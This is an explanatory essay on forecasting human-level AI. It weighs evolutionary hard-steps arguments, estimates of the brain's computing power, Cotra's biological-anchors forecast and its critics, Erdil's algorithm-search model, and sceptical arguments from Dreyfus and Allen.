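Chimpanzees are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily than their own intelligence suggests. Their ancestors separated from ours only about six million years ago, so most of the abilities they share with people come from a common ancestor and did not evolve independently. They do show that evolution needed little time to produce the abilities that only humans have.

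One large gap in the evidence from convergence is that octopuses, crows and people all inherited a nervous system from the same worm, and that nervous system may itself have been an unlikely development. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 separate times, by a count cited in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025), but Shulman and Bostrom note that all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of the early nervous system could have made later brains possible in the same way.

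The other gap is between a crow and a person, because no other living species has reached human level. A crow's brain might work in a way that can't be extended that far, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess but can't do other work. On the other hand, the first species to develop technology may stop others from following. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our ancestors then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether that happened to the Neanderthals.

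### The timing of hard steps

In 1983 Carter noticed that people appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, which is the same order of magnitude as the planet's habitable lifetime. He took that lifetime to be about 10 billion years, the lifetime of the Sun. He saw no reason why evolution should typically take about as long as a star lasts to produce intelligence. He concluded that it typically takes much longer, because if it took much less time, people should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it does take much longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do usually produce it late.

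He explained this with what others now call hard steps, changes that intelligence requires but that would, on average, take longer than a planet stays habitable. The candidates researchers propose most often are the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animal bodies and humans.

The chance that a rare event has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t. The chance that n such events have happened in order is therefore proportional to tⁿ. So, among planets where every step succeeds, the share that finish within a fraction f of their habitable lifetime is

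share = fⁿ

Scientists now expect Earth to remain habitable for about another billion years, so people arrived roughly four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. If evolving intelligence takes one hard step, 80 per cent of the planets where intelligence evolves would reach it at least that early. With seven hard steps, the share would be 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, as the economist Robin Hanson also calculated. With 100, it would be about two in ten billion. The timing is compatible with anything from no hard steps to about seven, but not with hundreds.

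We can learn much less from the evolutionary record about how hard each step was. Hanson imagined someone who has an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, where outsiders hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years opens after 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, about as quickly as one that would normally take ten hours.

The steps closest to humans matter most for AI, since engineers with computers don't need to reproduce early steps such as the evolution of the cell. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last has just happened. In the model, the other six fall at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8 per cent. So there was probably at most one hard step between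 that common ancestor and humans. That's somewhat encouraging for engineers, but the model sets no limit on how hard a single step can be.

If there was such a step, it may have been language. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that evolution faced two exceptional obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without an interpreter, and a living cell builds its interpreter from instructions in the code, so both must arise together. They think language posed a similar problem. Even if they are right, AI developers didn't have to solve it again, because they train language models on text people have already written.

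### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps in the evolution of intelligence. Researchers usually identify hard steps by looking for changes that happened only once, but a change can look unique because other lineages that made it died out. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants acquired the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing separately, about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of it. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a second case.

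Mills and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why people arrived so late. People need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and Earth's atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through the planet's history so far. People would then be late because the planet was slow to become habitable for them, and no improbable steps would be needed to explain Carter's coincidence. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

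The NAU Review's *Is a nearby advanced alien civilization out there waiting to pounce* (2026) describes a later study based on a related view. The study, led by Chris Doughty of Northern Arizona University, assumes that evolution keeps pace with a planet's total photosynthesis to date. It estimates that the planet TRAPPIST-1e has captured only 21 per cent as much carbon as Earth, despite being billions of years older, and so may have nothing more advanced than microbes. The study applies the idea to other planets but doesn't test it.

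Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. He granted that each step might not have been possible until conditions were right. But he thought this left too much unexplained, including the fairly even gaps between the major changes, the similar length of time that Earth has left, and the absence of visible aliens. The even gaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because some researchers accept an event as a candidate only if it is well spaced from the others. The absence of visible aliens may not need explaining, since astronomers have searched very little of the sky. The match with Earth's remaining time is harder to dismiss, though it could be a coincidence.

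Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts part of the criticism and keeps the model. If the planet needs a total of D billion years to adjust after the earlier steps, the last of n steps is expected at

(n × H + D)/(n + 1)

where H is the habitable lifetime. Take H as 5.7 billion years and people's arrival as 4.56 billion. With no delays the formula gives n = 4. With 1.5 billion years of delays it gives about 2.7, so Watson settles on two or three hard steps, one of them the appearance of humans. His reason for counting humans is that a technological species could apparently have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years.

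The whole delay before people appeared is difficult to explain by oxygen alone, because even on the figures of Mills and colleagues, there had already been enough of it for about 400 million years. But a change that takes 400 million years isn't a hard step in Carter's sense, since it would usually happen within a planet's lifetime.

Astronomers may eventually settle part of the dispute by searching for oxygen-rich atmospheres on Earth-like planets. Mills and colleagues expect these atmospheres to be common on planets that are old enough, while Watson expects that searches will almost certainly find none. The result would matter a great deal to biologists but very little to AI forecasters, because it would mainly show how hard it was for photosynthesis to evolve.

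### The cost of running evolution again

If human intelligence was not very hard to evolve, engineers could in principle build human-level AI by copying evolution. They would simulate a population of creatures with brains, keep the most intelligent, vary them and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation this would take if engineers had to simulate as much brain activity as evolution used.

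They begin with the number of neurons, or nerve cells, alive at one time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and assigning each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly gives 10²⁴. They add a factor of ten for all other animals, which makes 10²⁵. Brains have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, so finishing within a year means running the simulation a billion (10⁹) times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. The total is

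10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second

for a whole year. To allow for simpler and more detailed models of a neuron, they give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. (The cheapest model they mention would put the bottom nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate even the bottom of the range was a century away.

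Training computation has since grown much faster than that. A year at 10³¹ FLOP per second comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, or three trillion times the 10²⁶ that the largest training runs had probably passed by 2025. With fivefold growth each year, training runs would reach that amount in about 18 years. But if spending had to grow by a factor of 1.7 a year to sustain this, it would rise about 14,000-fold, to several quadrillion dollars a year, which is far more than the world economy could pay.

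Engineers could certainly do better than a straight copy of evolution. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and it often favoured animals that matured quickly over animals that learned well. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings in computation could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and see no good way to tell which. Starting from 10³⁷ FLOP per second, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude still leaves far too much computation for the search to be feasible, while a saving of 25 leaves 10¹² FLOP per second, a small fraction of what one modern chip can do. Some compute-based forecasts use a figure of this kind as their highest estimate of what human-level AI needs, but it isn't useful for much else.

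Simulating evolution could also take more computation than estimated, because the estimate covers only one planet's history and leaves out the creatures' environment. If intelligence arises on only one living planet in a billion, engineers should expect to simulate about a billion histories before one produces it.

A search can be certain to succeed and still take too long to be useful. In Hanson's example, a lock with five dials takes 100 hours to open by trial and error, and each extra dial multiplies the time by ten. A lock with twelve dials would take about 114,000 years, even though everyone knows a combination exists. Evolution shows that human intelligence can be produced, but engineers need a faster way to find out how.

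The method engineers have found so far is very unlike evolution. Training corrects a network's errors directly, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations arising. Training also draws on human writing, which evolution never had. The resulting systems can already prove famous conjectures, using a minute fraction of the computation in these estimates. That is much better evidence that human-level AI is feasible than anything Moravec had in 1976. But it doesn't show that the same method can reproduce every human ability, and some of the abilities that evolution took longest to produce may also be hard for engineers to reproduce.

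## Estimating the difficulty from the brain's computing power

Repeating evolution's search would take far more computation than anyone could pay for, but engineers may only need to match its product, the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If researchers could estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, they would know roughly how fast a computer has to be to do the same work. If they could also estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and how quickly computing power is growing, they could estimate a date for human-level AI.

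Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to use the brain's computing power to estimate how hard human-level cognition is to reproduce. The best-known attempt, from 2020, gave a median date of about 2050, which now looks too late. Most of the error came from a single input unrelated to the brain.

### Counting the brain's operations

Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses. Most estimates of the brain's computing power use the same multiplication:

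operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a well-known estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Four years later, his *Singularity is Near Appendix* put the figure at 10¹⁶. With either estimate, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power around 2023.

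The 200 is almost certainly too high as an average. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second but rarely do, because each spike uses energy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With one spike a second instead of 200, Kurzweil's sum gives 10¹⁴.

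Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that its neurons spike 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so its synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. One FLOP may be enough to model a spike's arrival at a synapse, because its main effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by some amount, which a computer can treat as one addition. After allowing for learning and for how neurons decide when to fire, he found it plausible that matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

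Moravec used a different method, which avoids counting spikes. The retina, at the back of the eye, is a piece of nervous tissue whose job people understand fairly well, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

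10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

These figures differ by a factor of about 100, which is close agreement for a subject this uncertain. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is about what one modern AI chip can perform. In 2020, a chip costing around $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴, and a billion-dollar Japanese supercomputer could perform 4 × 10¹⁷, which is above his plausible range.

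### How the counts could be wrong

Moravec's method works only if the retina is typical of the brain. But the retina does a fairly fixed job, whereas much of the rest of the brain learns, and neuroscientists mostly don't know what its circuits compute. The estimate also depends on how one scales up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had estimated 10¹², based on switching operations. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

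Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's estimates have a different weakness, because a spike may do the work of more than one operation. A neuron's branches can combine the signals they receive in complicated ways. Kurzweil once allowed for this by assuming 1,000 calculations per spike, which gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹. Researchers who count the activity of individual proteins have reached 10²¹. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall, although he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward that view.

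It would be easier to judge between these figures if someone had reproduced a small nervous system. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of its connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Better data might not solve the problem. He describes an experiment in which two researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple computer chip. They could observe everything the chip did, but they could not work out how it processed information with these methods.

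Physics provides a looser limit. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a 20-watt brain can't perform more than roughly 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more than this, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

Even a perfect count of the brain's computation would show only how much is enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder who counts 100,000 learns that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many. A FLOP count also leaves out memory and the speed at which a computer can move data, either of which may limit a system before FLOP do.

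The biggest gap in these estimates is software. In 2004 a university connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's 1980s estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to make the machine think. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued decades earlier that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. He now looks partly right about the breakthroughs, though wrong about the computers. Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", but hoped that scanning the brain would supply the software.

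### From running a brain to training one

Machine learning offers a way to estimate part of the cost of software, because developers get a working program by training it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation this would take with the algorithms of 2020, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives these medians and weights:

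| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 1,000 to 1 million seconds per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
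| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 1 million to 1 billion seconds per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, is based on how much computation a brain performs while growing up. Thirty-two years is about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, because human-made devices are usually less efficient than natural ones, and because a low figure would have implied that some systems of the time had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly weren't.

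For the evolution anchor, Ajeya Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode. The resulting total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 1/3,000 of the total implied by Shulman and Bostrom's central estimate.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a network about as large as a brain and estimate how much experience it would need:

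training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The "horizon" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A second may be enough when the task is to predict the next word, while the results of a decision about running a company may take months to appear. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises Cotra's median about 300-fold, and she considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Evaluators now measure a related but different "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete.

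### Working out the date

In place of Cotra's full probability distributions, a simplified calculation can use a single average. Multiplying each median's exponent by its weight, and leaving out the 10 per cent reserved for "none of these", gives

(0.05 × 28 + 0.15 × 32 + 0.10 × 33 + 0.30 × 34.5 + 0.20 × 37 + 0.10 × 41) / 0.90 = 34.8

or nearly 10³⁵ FLOP. The most advanced language model of 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³. Developers therefore had to close a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion.

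They could close it with more computation or with better algorithms, which make each FLOP go further. Effective compute combines the two, by multiplying training computation by the gain from better algorithms since a base year, here 2020. Cotra expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025. As yearly factors, with two and a half years for algorithms, these multiply to

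1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 = 2.5

If growth is constant, the time needed to close a gap is

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth)

so 12 orders of magnitude take 12/0.398, or about 30 years, which gives 2050. Cotra's full model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, an even chance by 2052 and a 78 per cent chance by 2100. It was more complicated because she expected a burst of spending before 2025, capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP and assumed that prices would eventually stop falling.

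Constant growth is a big simplification, since nobody can keep multiplying their spending for ever. But in this example, a thousandfold error in the computation needed moves the date by seven and a half years, and an error in the growth rate can move it by much more.

### The number that was wrong

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared the growth rates that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, assumed with Epoch AI's newer data and projections. By Alexander's account, the two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later estimate was 10.7-fold. (His 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, perhaps because it includes the burst of spending before 2025.)

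For the same gap of 12 orders of magnitude, and again with constant growth:

- at 3.6-fold a year, 12/0.556 = about 22 years, or 2042
- at 10.7-fold a year, 12/1.029 = about 12 years, or 2032

Nearly all of that ten-year difference comes from the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement. The earlier forecasts assumed that algorithms improved by about 30 per cent a year. The later estimate was about 200 per cent, so the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Changing only this number raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to 3.6 × 3.0/1.3, or 8.3-fold, and closes the gap in 13 years. The other corrections together save only about one more year. When Crox reran Davidson's more elaborate model with the newer figures, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

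Cotra got the parts that looked harder to predict roughly right. She expected AI to improve mainly through more computation, which many people doubted at the time. She and Davidson were also close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper.

Her figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition. In that study, the best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The computation required had therefore halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, because researchers had been competing directly on that test and she doubted that progress towards a transformative model would be as quick. If she had kept the study's rate, the simple calculation above would give about 2044 instead of 2050. Most of the error came from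 the study's rate, and her adjustment added to it.

Alexander explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, researchers had found most of the easy savings in matching the performance of a 2012 network, while the most advanced language models still had much room for improvement. Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

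We can also test her anchors against the newer figures. If the largest training runs had reached about 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, and algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, those runs were equivalent to 10²⁶ × 3⁵, or about 2 × 10²⁸, FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median but only about 1/4,000 of the short-horizon anchor's. AI's effect on the world is not yet comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, so the lifetime anchor was probably somewhat too low. The main anchors have not yet been properly tested, because at 10.7-fold growth a year, training runs would reach the short-horizon figure around 2029 and the medium-horizon figure around 2031.

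### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he compares it to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting human-level AI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction is obviously absurd, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that a forecast based on computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about that difference.

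On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only for available computing power. Because researchers rarely lose knowledge, a forecast based on today's methods will usually overstate the computation needed. He also expected researchers to look for methods that need less computation instead of waiting until 2050 for the known ones to become affordable, so if human-level AI came in 2040, it would be built with methods that nobody in 2021 knew how to use.

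Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. One of his tests also cast doubt on the assumption that failed, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. He calculated that at this rate, AI methods would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021, which he found hard to believe. If methods had instead become three times more efficient each year, the figure would be about 14 million.

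Yudkowsky's prediction of a new route has done less well so far. Leading systems are still large neural networks, and more computation still improves them fairly predictably. Alexander finds only one important break in the trend since the forecast, the arrival around 2024 of models that do extra computation before answering. He doesn't think this was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. His judgment may be slightly harsh, because these models use computation at a stage that Cotra's estimate of training computation did not cover. But developers added this method to existing ones rather than replacing them.

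It is difficult to settle whether the anchors are arbitrary. Alexander points out that the high and low anchors largely cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a middling horizon barely changes the result. The simple average supports his point, since 10³⁴·⁸ is close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴. He concedes that this may have been luck. Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 33 years to close at 2.5-fold growth a year but less than 13 years at 10.7-fold.

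Yudkowsky also teased Cotra for confirming Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Forecasts have since stopped fitting the law. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, only 18 years ahead, and many forecasters now expect human-level AI within a few years.

### One or two inputs

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes and discusses, made a narrower complaint. He thought Cotra's long report rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend for computer chips to become cheaper and more powerful. If it continues for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of computation, even enough to simulate evolution, so the careful work on the anchors hardly matters.

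Moore's law has turned out not to be the crucial assumption, because spending has grown and algorithms have improved so quickly that human-level AI may arrive before the trend fails. Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs controlled the answer, but he was wrong to emphasize Moore's law. He mentioned only briefly that readers should also distrust the forecast for algorithms, since it rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

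Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified the technical fault that hid this. Cotra used wide ranges for the computation needed, but a single value for how fast algorithms would improve. If she had allowed their yearly improvement to range from 1.3-fold to threefold, the simple calculation would have given dates from about 2036 to 2050, and she would have assigned a much higher probability to human-level AI in the early 2030s.

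Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method differently. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI the way the model assumes, and that data or training environments might hold them back even if they had enough computation. He used the forecast only to rule out extreme views. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The bounds at the late end still look sensible. But he also had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 per cent, which is now an ordinary view. A wrong input can distort a method's bounds as well as its best guess.

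### Erdil's four conditions

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, turned to the brain because he argued that people who extrapolate from what AI can already do keep missing whole new abilities. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's important uses that left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers and estimated that human-level AI was a century or more away. Kurzweil, reasoning from the brain and Moore's law, had predicted in 1999 that it would arrive in 2029, which looks far better today than Hanson's estimate.

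For any mental task that people can do, Erdil lists four things that should together be enough for a neural network to do it:

1. about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the network, which is roughly what the brain performs
2. about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, which is what a brain performs in its first 30 years
3. a training algorithm that takes up much less than 100 megabytes and that an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP
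4. as much training data as a person takes in while learning

The human genome limits the algorithm's size, because it has to contain whatever learning method people are born with. Physics limits how much useful computation could have happened during evolution, and this in turn limits the search.

Erdil thinks developers already have the computing power and the data for most tasks. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023. Since AI still couldn't match people at everything, he concluded that the missing condition was the algorithm. Of his claims about the other conditions, the one about data is the most debatable. A language model reads far more text than any person, but a surgeon or a manager learns largely by acting and seeing what happens, and developers have much less data of that kind.

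To turn this into a probability, he treated the development of AI as a search for the right algorithm. He estimated that developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on it so far. He then assumed that the total needed was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that amount and 10⁴⁵. He expected cumulative computation to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which is three orders of magnitude. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is

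3 / (45 − 30) = 20 per cent

Starting from 10²⁶, it is 3/19, or 16 per cent. He halved the 20 per cent to 10 per cent to allow for the possibility that the whole model is wrong. He thought even this was too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run it, and can spread the cost of training over many copies.

Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude is a common choice when someone has no idea how large a number is. It's much more sensible than spreading it evenly over FLOP, which would put almost all the probability near 10⁴⁵ and make the chance of success by 2030 about one in a trillion. But the result depends heavily on this choice. If human researchers search much more cleverly than evolution did, the chance per order of magnitude might start high and fall steadily to zero at 10⁴⁵, which would raise the 20 per cent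 to 36 per cent. If the brain's algorithm is very hard to find, the chance might instead start at zero and rise steadily, which would lower the 20 per cent to 4 per cent.

The upper limit is also uncertain. If it is set at Cotra's median of 10⁴¹ for evolution, an even spread gives a chance of 3/11, or 27 per cent. If an observation selection effect hides a billion failed planets for every success, the search might take a billion times more computation than Erdil allowed, and the chance falls to 3/24, or about 13 per cent. Computation may also be a poor measure of this kind of search, since a researcher can have a good idea without running a computer.

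The calculation also leaves out how well AI systems perform, except that they hadn't yet reached human level. If cumulative computation has grown steadily since March 2025, when Erdil was writing, then by December 2026 developers would have covered about 0.9 of the three orders of magnitude without finding the complete algorithm. The calculation would then put the chance of success by 2030 at 2.1/14.1, or 15 per cent, down from 20. But over those 21 months AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and began to do a growing share of AI research, so it would be strange to conclude that human-level AI by 2030 had become less likely.

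## Arguments that machines cannot reach human thought by present methods

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power assume that engineers will eventually learn to turn enough computation into thought. Many philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers doubt this. Some think no computer will ever match human thought. Others think a computer could, but not with the methods developers now use to train neural networks. If either group is right, more computation alone won't produce human-level thought, and forecasts that extrapolate from computing power predict it too early, perhaps by decades.

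### Sixty years of missed dates

AI researchers have long been too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, forecast that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985. Two years later Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, said researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Both forecasts appear in American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from when Microsoft's Office Assistant was considered a successful use of AI. In the 1970s no program could follow a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old, and by 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

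In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that its discoveries had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and he blamed much of the shortfall on combinatorial explosion. Many programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps but 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. Programs that did well on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report.

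Speech recognition disappointed people for even longer. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many others thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so every year for decades. Bill Gates at various times expected speech recognition to become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) used speech recognition as an example of diminishing returns, because gains in accuracy were getting smaller.

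Some early forecasts failed partly for lack of computing power. The fastest computer of 1965 performed about three million operations a second. If Moravec is right that matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, that computer was too slow by a factor of more than 30 million, and better ideas probably couldn't have made up the difference by 1985. Simon's mistake is therefore weak evidence against forecasts made when enough computing power is available.

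Speech recognition is a better precedent for the sceptics. By Pieraccini's account, it took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology" to meet the expectations of the 1990s. This supports doubts about the methods of the time, but machines did eventually learn to understand speech. The record is a good reason to distrust researchers who feel that they are nearly there. But researchers can also underestimate how close they are, and forecasts from the past few years have mostly expected too little progress.

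### Knowledge that nobody can state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. This is tacit knowledge, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea to attack AI, in a 1965 report that compared the field with alchemy and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. In outline, his argument was:

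1. Skilled people rely on knowledge that they can't state as rules.
2. A computer can use only knowledge that someone has stated as rules.
3. So a computer can't match skilled people.

Dreyfus thought that most human skill consists of responding to a situation without deliberate thought, and that it depends on having a body and growing up among other people. For example, a learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine.

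He was right about the AI he was criticising. The company Cycorp spent years trying to give computers common sense by writing it down, but the result was closer to a huge dictionary than to a mind. American Heritage describes a database of millions of entries, including one that defines a mother as a female parent.

The second premise is false for machine learning, because systems such as CheXNet learn from examples instead of stated rules. Developers of speech recognition made their largest gains when they stopped relying on hand-made descriptions of speech and trained networks on recordings. In 1992 Dreyfus accepted that part of his objection did not apply to neural networks. He still doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do, because they don't share our bodies and needs.

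The remaining argument concerns data. A network can pick up unstated knowledge only if that knowledge leaves traces in its examples. A good novelist's sense of pace leaves many traces in text, but a plumber's sense of how tight a joint should be leaves very few. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that practical intelligence of this kind is out of reach for machines because nobody could ever supply suitable training data. That seems too strong, since robots can record their own attempts and cameras can record people's. But these data are much slower and more expensive to collect than text. For cognitive work, the harder cases are probably skills like a manager's sense of which colleague to trust, which people pick up over years and almost never write down.

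### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, when machines would far surpass human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that engineers could get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to happen by 2045.

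Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because each discovery reveals more variety to explain. They thought the same obstacle applied to AI research and to duplicating a brain, since a scan is of little use to someone who doesn't know how the parts behave.

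In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising. His more substantial defence was that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it is fairly small. (Erdil's limit on the size of the brain's learning algorithm uses the same idea.) Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) had already objected that a process can add a great deal of information to what it started with. Similarly, the number of transistors in a processor doesn't measure the complexity of all the software that runs on it.

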